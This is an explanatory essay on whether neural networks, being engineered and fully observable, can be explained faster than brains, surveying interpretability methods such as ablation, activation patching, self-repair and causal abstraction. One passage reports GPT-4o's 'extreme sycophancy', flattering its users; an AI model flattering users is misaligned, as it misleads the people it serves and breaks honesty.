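# Whether engineered, fully observable systems should be explained faster than natural ones

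## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that can perform tasks such as translating text, recognising images and writing software. Their behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by an automatic training process. People build these networks and can read every number inside them, but nobody can fully explain how a large one arrives at its answers. Interpretability researchers try to provide such explanations. Some of them expect faster progress than in research on brains and cells, because a network sits on a computer, where they can inspect it and run almost any experiment on it. Sceptics answer that networks are so large, and so unlike ordinary machines, that this access helps less than it seems to. The dispute is as much about the philosophy of science as about engineering, because it depends on what slows an explanation down and on what an explanation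 is.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, loosely named after the biological neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative sum with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1, the sum is 4 and the neuron outputs 4. If the second weight is changed to −1, the sum becomes −2 and the neuron outputs 0. The weights stay the same from one use of the network to the next, while the *activations*, the numbers that the neurons output, change with the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights.

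No programmer picks those weights. What people do choose, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, set out, is an architecture (the plan of layers and connections), a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing on the data. The usual learning rule is *gradient descent*:

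$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, L is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of each step. The gradient, ∇L, measures for each weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, so subtracting it moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step a great many times. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to knobs, like a shower's temperature control, that training turns a little after each error. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

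Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer takes in text cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and its basic training task is to predict the next one. Its distinctive component is the *attention head*, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For each position, the head scores every earlier position and brings in a blend of their information, weighted by score. After "the keys to the cabinet", for example, a head might carry forward the fact that "keys" is plural, so that the network predicts "are" rather than "is". Researchers call a set of components and connections a *circuit* if they think it carries out one identifiable computation like this.

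Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Students in deep-learning courses read and understand the code, but Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who could say how the trained network told a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights and the arithmetic.

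### Four properties that people run together

Most people, including Trott, do not know exactly how a toaster oven works, but they assume that someone does. This is a good assumption for toasters because they combine several properties, and a system can have some of these properties without the others.

An *engineered system* is one that people brought about on purpose, whether or not anyone chose its inner parts. A *designed system*, such as a toaster, is an engineered system whose parts someone chose, each for a stated function. A neural network is an engineered system but, below the level of its architecture, also a *grown system*, because training determined its inner parts, much as evolution determined those of an animal. *Observability* is how fully people can read a system's parts and states. An *intervention* sets some part to a chosen value to see what changes, and people can intervene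 more freely on some systems than on others.

| System | Did people make it? | Did someone choose each part for a function? | Can researchers read every part and state? | Can they change any part at will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS 6502 microprocessor (about 3,500 transistors) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a simulation | Yes, in a simulation |
| Trained neural network (up to hundreds of billions of weights) | Yes | No | Yes, with access to the weights | Yes, with access to the weights |
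| The worm *C. elegans* (302 neurons) | No | No | In part: the wiring, but not everything each connection does | In part: researchers can destroy single neurons |
| Human brain (about 86 billion neurons) | No | No | Very little | Very little |

People can design a system that outsiders still cannot see into. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) uses the microprocessor from the Apple I and the Atari game console as a stand-in for a laboratory animal. Although the chip is small, a team had to strip off its epoxy, photograph the silicon under a microscope and build a simulator from the pictures before outsiders could read the voltage on every wire. A perfect computer copy of a worm would be the opposite case, since every part of it could be read and changed even though nobody designed the worm.

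The gap is enormous for the brain. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena in terms of neuron activity* puts the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons, at around 10^15. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, noted that the number of neurons researchers could record at once was doubling about every 7.4 years. At that rate, it would be more than a century before researchers could record every neuron in the circuits that control complex behaviour in mammals.

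The network's row needs its own caveat because companies keep the weights of many leading models secret. Only a company's staff can fully observe these models, and outsiders can read very little of them.

### What "explained" can mean

By a modest standard, someone has explained a system when they can predict what it will do in new cases. This is too easy for networks, because anyone who has the weights can get the output by running the network, without learning how it works. Gao and Ganguli borrow a stricter version from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Physicists can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow without simulating every case numerically. An explanation of a network should likewise let someone predict its behaviour without running it. *Intelligibility*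 is the degree to which people can grasp how a system's parts produce its behaviour and use that to predict new cases, and a fully observable system can have very little of it.

Another standard is the ability to repair a system. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists studying a broken transistor radio by their usual methods, sorting the components by shape and colour and removing them one at a time. They would succeed if one part had burnt out and looked different from a working one. They would probably fail if several parts were out of tune, since bad tuning isn't visible, whereas a trained repairman could fix the radio. Jonas and Kording describe a related but stricter test, in which people understand a part when they can describe its inputs, outputs and the step between them accurately enough for a synthetic part to replace it.

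Being able to fix a system is weaker evidence of understanding it than it may seem. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes the "extreme sycophancy" of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had begun to flatter its users. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit in the model that caused it.

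The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a fuller standard with three levels. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with a supermarket cash register. At the *computational* level, the register adds. At the *algorithmic* level, it represents numbers in some form, perhaps as decimal digits, and follows some procedure, perhaps adding the rightmost column first and carrying. At the *implementation* level, it carries out that procedure with gears or silicon. An answer at one level does not settle the others, since two registers can add equally well while one works in decimal and the other in binary.

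The implementation level of a neural network is the easy one to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that researchers know essentially everything about it formally, because it consists of matrix multiplications. Higher levels are harder to explain, and there they set a demanding standard. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to a model, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's actual activations. For example, if a network did sums by looking up answers in a memorised table, an explanation that it adds column by column would fail this test even if it predicted every answer.

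### Explanation lag

*Explanation lag* is the time from the first clear report of a phenomenon to an explanation that specialists accept. Its length depends heavily on which standard they apply. In *grokking*, for example, a network appears for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts getting unseen examples right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before leaving on vacation. The first papers appeared in 2022, and more followed in 2023 as others tried to explain it. Someone satisfied with a worked-out mechanism in a small network could put the lag at about a year. Someone who wants a general theory of how networks learn would have said in April 2026 that the lag had not ended, since Simon and colleagues wrote then that the field had no unified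 framework to explain why or how networks perform as they do.

Designed systems are a poor basis for this comparison. A microprocessor has a lag of roughly zero for the behaviour its engineers intended, because they had the explanation on paper before the chip existed. Comparing that with the centuries people have spent on the brain would measure the benefit of design and reveal almost nothing about the benefit of being able to see inside.

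### The argument and two ways to read it

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Engineered, observable systems allow far more experiments than natural systems do, and cheaper ones.
2. A shortage of experiments is the main thing that slows explanation.
3. So people should be able to explain engineered, observable systems sooner.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe observations of networks as exact, experiments on them as perfectly reproducible, and interventions as possible at any point and to any precision. The claim about what slows explanation is much more doubtful. Jonas and Kording wrote their paper to challenge what they report as a popular belief among neuroscientists, that their field is "primarily data limited". Gao and Ganguli had already noted in 2015 that researchers knew an artificial network's full wiring, the activity of every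 neuron and the entire course of its training, and could do virtually any experiment they wished, yet a meaningful understanding "still eludes us". A decade later, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* also praised the access but called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it still lacked an agreed framework.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much rides on this. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the time an explanation takes goes on experiments, that the rest goes on finding the right concepts, and that full access makes the experiments *s* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

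$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If experiments became a thousand times faster, how much sooner an explanation arrived would depend on how much of the total time experiments used to take. If they took nine-tenths of it, the explanation would arrive about ten times sooner. If they took half, it would arrive about twice as soon, and if they took a tenth, the gain in speed would be about 11 per cent. Separating experiments from the rest of the work is crude, because faster experiments also help people find concepts, but better access still can't save more time than the lack of access was adding.

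The conclusion has a cautious reading and a bold one. The cautious reading is that when other things, such as size and complexity, are equal, people will explain the more accessible of two systems first. This is hard to deny, since a researcher with full access can do everything a researcher with partial access can, and is free to ignore the extra information. Lillicrap and Kording think there can be "no doubt" that a network trained to classify photographs is easier to understand than a human brain, for this reason. But they also list ways in which other things might not be equal. Brains may be more modular than networks, or closer to linear, or so noisy that much of the fine detail can be left out.

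The bold reading is a *forecast* that researchers will explain deep learning in fewer years than they have needed for comparable natural phenomena. That depends on more than access, including how large networks become, how quickly new ones replace those just studied, how many people do the work, and whether a compact explanation exists. The cautious claim could be true even if deep learning takes a century to explain, provided it would have taken two centuries if researchers could not look inside the networks.

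### From Vico to learning mechanics

The idea that makers have a special claim to knowledge is much older than computers. Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, argued in 1710 that the true and the made are interchangeable (*verum et factum convertuntur*), so that people can know the truth about what they themselves make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* explains that, on this view, only God can know the natural world, because he made it, while human beings can understand the human world because they made it. Geometry counts as something people make. *Introduction to Giambattista Vico's New Science* opens with sayings that include "We demonstrate geometry because we make it" and a companion saying that if we could demonstrate physics, we could make it.

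In the passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* quotes, a maker knows the "genus or mode by which a thing is made". Vico used this principle against Descartes, arguing that the mind does not make itself and so does not know how it came about, however clear its ideas seem. The principle only partly supports optimism about explaining neural networks. People know the equations used to make a network, but they did not make its individual weights in Vico's sense, so the principle does not imply that they understand those weights.

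*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1976 Turing Award lecture, put the argument in a form closer to laboratory practice. It treated each new program as an experiment that researchers can open up and inspect. "Neither machines nor programs are black boxes," they said. They argued that nobody needs to build 100 copies of a theorem prover to show statistically that it has too many possibilities to search, because reading the program in the light of a few runs reveals the flaw. This was a fair description of programs in which a person had written every instruction. It fits trained networks less well, because they consist of numbers that nobody individually chose to mean anything.

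Potts restated the case in August 2025, in a discussion paper for a meeting of interpretability researchers. He was answering sceptics who hold that the best models are bound to be uninterpretable, or that faithful explanations grow with the system until they are too complicated to be useful. He replied that networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be much easier to understand than biological systems, and biologists seem undaunted. He offered this as how things look "on the face of it" and allowed that current methods might not succeed. The word "designed" is the weak point in his argument. People designed the architecture and the training procedure, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are not sceptics about interpretability, say of the resulting systems that "we did not design" them. Potts still has a case without that word, but it rests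 mainly on our access to the networks.

Simon and colleagues make the purest version of the access argument. Physicists usually have to infer a system's governing equations from observations, whereas in deep learning the "equations of motion" are already written down, and anyone running an experiment can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value. The obstacle, they say, is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Architecture, data, task and learning rule interact in nonlinear, high-dimensional ways, and no one has found a simple description of the data. They still expect to find underlying regularities, and propose a *learning mechanics* that would predict coarse quantities much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas. Potts has a different goal. A theory could predict a network's loss very accurately without explaining what any particular attention head does, so either goal could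 be achieved without the other.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) disagrees with Simon and colleagues mostly over the word "opaque". They use it for a process when something about it is hidden, while the paper uses it for a process people do not understand, a difficulty it attributes largely to complexity. The paper therefore describes learning as opaque even to designers who have full access to it. Both describe a system that is nearly fully observable but, so far, not very intelligible.

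## Recording, ablation and unlimited intervention

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's, and his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the reasons. He argued that after decades of work neuroscientists had only started to understand the brain, so people who wanted to understand networks quickly should exploit their advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". Most of his examples come from image-recognition networks, but nearly all of the advantages carry over to language models.

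### How the two laboratories compare

The clearest advantage of engineered systems is that they are easier to record. A researcher studying an artificial neural network can record every neuron's response to millions of images, without noise or fatigue, and can later record from the same neurons unchanged. Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons, which they can't freely choose, and for a limited number of stimuli. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes major advances over the past decade in recording brain activity at both larger and finer scales, but calls a theory that links this activity to intelligent behaviour "elusive". One reason is that many laboratories have moved from tightly controlled tasks to animals that behave freely, so much of the neural activity is driven by factors the experimenter doesn't control. Ba and colleagues have built software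 that splits a single neuron's response on a single trial into components, such as a dopamine neuron's responses to a reward's value and to how much attention it attracts. People still have to label the components and decide whether they are real, as do researchers who apply similar software to language models, even though their recordings are perfect.

Wiring is the next difference. Neuroscientists have put great effort into the *connectome*, the complete map of the connections in a nervous system. Olah points out that even a finished map would not give the strength of each connection, or show whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. A network's weights supply both, for every connection. (Many image networks also reuse the same weights across the picture, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study.)

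Finding out what a neuron responds to is harder. If one becomes active for pictures of dogs' heads, it might be detecting the whole head, only an ear, or something in the background that tends to appear with dogs. *Feature visualisation* helps to separate these possibilities. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the neuron more active. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it excited the neuron, so a complete head suggests a different answer from a lone eye. One weakness is that the result depends partly on constraints that researchers add to the optimisation. Neuroscientists use an indirect version of the method, in which they train an artificial network to predict a biological neuron's responses and then optimise images for this stand-in. Olah doubted that this establishes causes equally well, because an image may contain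 things that excite the stand-in but are not needed to excite the real cell.

Anyone with a neural network's weights can set any neuron to any value or change a single connection. The nearest equivalent in neuroscience is *optogenetics*, which uses light to silence chosen neurons or make them fire. By 2021 researchers had removed trees and windows from generated pictures by switching off neurons, and had stopped a game-playing agent from detecting one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. One group had rewritten a large piece of an image network from scratch and inserted it into the model. This is close to Jonas and Kording's test, which says that people understand a part when they can build a synthetic replacement for it.

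The last advantage is that everyone can study the same network. Two neuroscientists who work on the same species are studying different brains, and each soon loses access even to the neurons in their own experiment, because probes come out, animals die and neurons change. Researchers who study InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, have identical copies. Olah and his collaborators know that the neuron labelled 4c:447 detects cars, and others can build on that finding by studying the same neuron. Neuroscientists can share data, and *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* describes initiatives such as DANDI, an open archive of recordings, which aim to make results easier to replicate. A second laboratory can reanalyse an archived recording, but it can't run a new experiment on the neurons that produced it.

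Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the available data to a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on every neuron. Researchers still need experiments to explain the data, and they rely mainly on two kinds.

### An ablation and a patching experiment

An *ablation* removes a part of a network, or replaces its output with an uninformative value, to see what changes. Interpretability researchers often practise on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads, in 12 layers of 12. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". The model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and researchers use the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" as their measure of success. To ablate a head, they:

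1. run the model on the prompt and write down the gap between the two scores;
2. run it again, but replace the chosen head's output with, say, zeros, and let all later layers compute from there;
3. compare the two gaps, and repeat with many similar prompts.

If removing a head shrinks the gap a lot, the head presumably matters. Earlier researchers had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an original gap of 2.57 and found that removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28. The change was small because other heads made up for the loss, so it doesn't show that these three hardly matter.

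*Activation patching* replaces a part's output with the output that the same part produced on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, a researcher:

1. runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations;
2. runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one component's output with the saved value;
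3. checks how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris";
4. repeats this for every component of interest.

The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any change in the output comes from components that process the landmark. The same procedure with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would find where the model represents the language. But patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" would miss any component that ensures the answer is a country.

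The direction of patching matters too. In the example the researcher spoils a working run, which shows whether a component is *necessary*. Putting a good value into a spoiled run shows whether it is *sufficient*. Suppose that components A and B both feed C. If C needs both of them, spoiling either one breaks the behaviour, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. If C needs just one of them, repairing either restores the behaviour, but spoiling only one doesn't break it. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit. Patching in the other direction as well takes about twice the computation, which is still very little for a network.

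### What free intervention saves

The saving can be worked out for an idealised case. Suppose researchers have N variables and know nothing about how they affect one another. They want the *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In each experiment they set one or more variables at random, which cuts those variables off from their usual causes, and see which others vary with them. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved how many experiments they need in the worst case:

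$$\text{one variable at a time: } N-1 \qquad\quad \text{any number at once: } \lfloor\log_2 N\rfloor + 1$$

The second number is much smaller because each experiment tests many pairs at once. To determine how two variables are related, researchers need one experiment that randomises only one of them, plus another that randomises only the other or neither. With eight variables, they could randomise variables 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first experiment, 1, 2, 5 and 6 in the second, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the third. For any two variables, at least one of these experiments randomises one and not the other. All three randomise variable 1, so they can't show what affects it. A fourth experiment that randomises nothing provides that information. That makes four experiments, compared with seven if researchers could randomise only one variable at a time.

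The gap widens as N grows. For 144 variables, controlling one at a time takes 143 experiments, while controlling any number at once takes 8. A laboratory that could control eight variables at a time would need 44, by the formula that Eberhardt and colleagues give for such cases.

The proof assumes that researchers measure every common cause, that there are no feedback loops and that the statistics contain no errors. The first two assumptions fail for brains, because most neurons go unrecorded and brains are full of feedback. Both hold for a single pass through a transformer, because researchers can record everything and information flows only from earlier layers to later ones.

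But researchers who study networks don't need these experiments to find the low-level graph, because the architecture already gives it to them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes their position as almost the opposite of ordinary causal research, because they know the causal model with complete certainty but not what its variables mean. It isn't clear whether they should study neurons, heads, whole layers or combinations that cut across all of these. The theorem therefore measures how much a neuroscientist would gain from unlimited intervention. Network researchers use their experiments to find out which parts of the graph matter for a given behaviour and what those parts compute.

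That job can be far bigger. The table shows how many ablations would be needed to test every combination of heads in GPT-2 small, and how long they would take at an assumed rate of 100 a second.

| Heads removed together | Number of ablations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 1.4 seconds |
| Two | 10,296 | 1 minute 43 seconds |
| Three | 487,344 | 81 minutes |
| Any combination | about 2 × 10^43 | about 7 × 10^33 years |

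A network researcher could remove every pair or trio of heads from a model in a morning, which no neuroscientist could do with the parts of a single brain. But if the heads interacted in arbitrary ways, this speed would not be enough, because nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the combinations. Researchers have to hope that most effects are additive, or find a small group of components worth testing in full. Yavuz (2026) took the second approach in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, choosing 12 neurons at a time in small language models and testing all 4,096 subsets of each group.

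### Ablation can create states that never occur naturally

When part of a network is ablated, the network may fail because it has lost information, or because the replacement value has disrupted its later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first effect *deletion* and the second *spoofing*, and only deletion shows what the ablated part was contributing.

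The usual replacement values differ in how much they mislead the rest of the network. Zero is easy to use but arbitrary, since it has no special meaning in the network and the replaced part may never produce it. The part's average output over many prompts disrupts the network less. A *resampled* value, which is the part's output on some other prompt, does occur in practice but may carry misleading information about that other prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, add that averages and resampled values preserve whatever is the same across all the prompts. This lets a researcher study how a model picks the right name without also disabling its grammar.

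Li and Janson looked for the constant value that harms the model's performance least. Like zeros, averages and resampled values, this *optimal* value contains no information about the current prompt, so any damage they cause beyond that of the optimal value must come from spoofing. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, with sentences like the one about Mary and John.

| Replacement value | Damage from the optimal value, as a share of the damage from this one (median component) |
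|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.1% |
| Average output | 33.0% |
| Resampled output | 17.7% |

By this estimate, most of the damage that the standard ablation methods measured was an artefact. Spoofing accounted for two-thirds of it with the least damaging method and nearly nine-tenths with zero ablation.

Yavuz found a case in which the artefact could easily have been mistaken for a discovery. The model answered two-option questions about capital cities, and setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Setting 12 random neurons to zero, the usual check that a group is special, had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons their values from *other* capital questions, the preference barely changed either. The neurons had nearly the same activity whatever the question was. The model needed this steady activity, but there was no evidence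 that it carried information about particular capitals.

Researchers can still produce unnatural states from natural values by combining them in unnatural ways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a network's natural states are points inside a circle of radius r. Take the first coordinate from a state on the far right of the circle and the second from a state at the very top. The patched state lies r√2 from the centre, outside the circle, although each coordinate came from a natural state. Grant and colleagues found such departures with three popular intervention methods. Some are harmless because they don't affect what the later layers compute. Others can activate pathways that are normally idle, and these may produce the result that the researcher predicted. As a partial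 remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps patched states close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion weights, this reduced the departures without making the intervention less accurate.

Researchers also make many other choices, such as whether to remove a head entirely or only its connection to one later head. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven published studies and found that no two were the same. They showed that small changes in method could greatly alter how well a known circuit seemed to reproduce the full model's behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) had already reported that the choice of metric and of spoiled prompt could change the conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices and concluded that evidence about circuits is not robust to reasonable changes in analysis.

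A single ablation can mislead because it may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Destroying brain tissue, or forcing neurons to fire with light, carries the same risk, so the problem does little to reduce the advantage network researchers have over neuroscientists. A network researcher who suspects an artefact can restore the part and try all four replacement values on the same prompt within seconds, whereas a neuroscientist can't restore a destroyed neuron and destroy it again in a different way.

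### Other parts can compensate for the missing one

McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers, one at a time, from a language model with seven billion weights while it completed factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They expected each removal to weaken the answer by at least as much as the layer directly contributed to it, since later layers might also depend on that layer, but the effect was often smaller. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally suppress the leading answer did so less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together offset about 70 per cent of the loss. Some researchers had attributed this *self-repair* to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off, but this model was trained without dropout.

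Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but its size varied widely from token to token, and it sometimes more than made up for the loss. Perhaps 30 per cent of it occurred because transformers rescale their total activity before producing an answer, so when one contribution disappears the others count for more.

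Self-repair explains the puzzling result with Mary and John. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for the three name movers. When Gong and colleagues removed the backups together with the name movers, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. Removing the 144 heads one at a time would therefore understate the importance of both groups, since the backups compensate for missing name movers but do little while the name movers are working. Self-repair also shows how much the theorem about numbers of experiments depends on its assumptions, one of which is that influences never cancel out exactly. If compensation were perfect, randomising a head would leave the output unchanged, and researchers would draw no arrow from that head to the output.

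Researchers who already know the main heads can find the backups with relatively few evaluations. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each of the other 141 heads, first with the name movers in place and then without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This takes 284 evaluations, including two shared baselines, far fewer than testing every pair. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

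The cause of self-repair is still disputed. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation was unlikely. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39 per cent of the repair in GPT-2 small to two heads that normally suppress the name that the name movers promote. Once the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works this way, and they tested this by turning parts down gradually. Their scale runs from +1, a part's normal value on a prompt, to −1, its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. An ordinary ablation is a dose of unknown size on this scale, because replacing a part's value with zero or an average puts it at a different point for each prompt.

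In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 downstream components they tested responded reliably and roughly in proportion to how much the main part was weakened. Most of them were *counterweights*, which had been opposing the main part all along. The same was true of seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict a counterweight's strength from the weights alone. These results fit badly with Gong and colleagues' picture of dormant backups that a removal activates, because such a backup would not contribute more until the main part had weakened enough. However, three of the ten heads did not follow the pattern and may work differently.

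Brains also compensate for injuries, but partly by changing their connections over days or months, which makes it hard to separate the original mechanism from the repair. A network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so its whole response happens within one run. Researchers can record that response and then undo the damage.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

The most serious objection is that even perfect experiments may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations such as AND and OR in many ways, so the question was which way the network used, and where in the network.

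"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once" tests both of the strategies that interpretability researchers use, on a network that computes XOR. The first strategy is to find circuits and then interpret them. Running each possible piece of the network by itself, with everything else deleted, revealed 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Reading each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation that fitted its activity gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. With only two candidate algorithms, there were 159 ways to match one of them to the neurons so that every intervention had the predicted effect, and these included matches for both algorithms.

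As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, yielded 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These are still toy networks, and one result suggests that they exaggerate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model has to use its neurons for far more tasks, so it may have less room for spare circuits, but it does have some. In one of Yavuz's tests, the right answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* was "Scar". Yavuz patched in the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba",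 and the model switched to "Simba". Across three models, patching 12 neurons flipped the preferred answer to 28 such riddles. In 17 of these cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer alone, so neither subset was the only place where the model made its choice.

Researchers who start with an algorithm rely on *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match its variables to the network's internal states so that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always lead to the same output. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might have one variable that records the order of the names and a rule that uses it to choose the answer. Researchers then look for a *map* that translates the network's activations into this variable. They usually allow only linear maps, so they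 look for the variable along certain directions in the space of activations, although the definition doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without the restriction the test cannot show which algorithm a network uses. If the map can be any reversible function, then, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some state that produces it. A complicated enough map can then perform the algorithm itself, whatever the network was doing, by recovering the input from the activations, computing what the algorithm would do, and selecting a state that makes the network do the same.

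Sutter and colleagues used a neural network as the map and matched the algorithm for choosing the right name to untrained language models with random weights. Interventions gave the predicted output 100 per cent of the time. They also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that could not do the task. With linear maps, accuracy came close to perfect only in a fully trained model that could choose the right name. Linear maps therefore make the test informative, but researchers have to assume that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks don't always do so.

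An explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. If an explanation correctly predicts what a network will do and how to change it, an engineer may not care that others would work as well. Having several explanations is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether a model is using a particular procedure, because they may match on every case tested so far and differ on the next. Stricter standards would help. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out as well as those it includes, but they found that preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one.

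Neuroscientists face the same difficulty and are less able to measure it. Méloux and colleagues could count 45,543 rival explanations because they could run every piece of the network separately, whereas someone who has explained a brain circuit usually cannot find out how many other explanations would fit. But none of these rivals remains because of a lack of experiments, which is a problem for the argument about speed. Choosing between them takes a better idea of what should count as an explanation, and faster experiments help least with that part of the work.

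## Exact reruns, and a training history in place of evolution

An *exact rerun* repeats a computation, changing only what the experimenter chooses to change. This lets a researcher who removes one part of a network attribute any difference in the result to the removal. Rerunning a trained network on a prompt takes seconds and shows which parts produce an answer. Rerunning the network's training shows how it came to have those parts, and can take minutes for a toy network and months for a leading language model.

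### Searching a saved training run

Suppose that a model can close quotation marks correctly, and a researcher wants to know when it acquired the skill. The developers saved 1,024 checkpoints, and the last one has the skill. If the skill never disappeared once it had arrived, the researcher can start in the middle. If checkpoint 512 has the skill, it first appeared there or earlier, and if not, it appeared later. Either way, 512 candidates remain. The next test leaves 256, the one after that leaves 128, and so on. For N checkpoints, the number of tests is

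$$\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$$

which is 10 for 1,024 checkpoints and only 20 for a million.

The researcher now knows that the skill appeared between one checkpoint and the next. With the training data and software, they can load the earlier checkpoint and repeat that stretch of training with one change, such as leaving out some documents or holding one attention head fixed. If the skill no longer appears, the model needed those documents, or changes in that head, to learn it at that point, though it might still learn it later. Researchers can't rerun an animal's learning this way because they can't return its brain to an earlier state.

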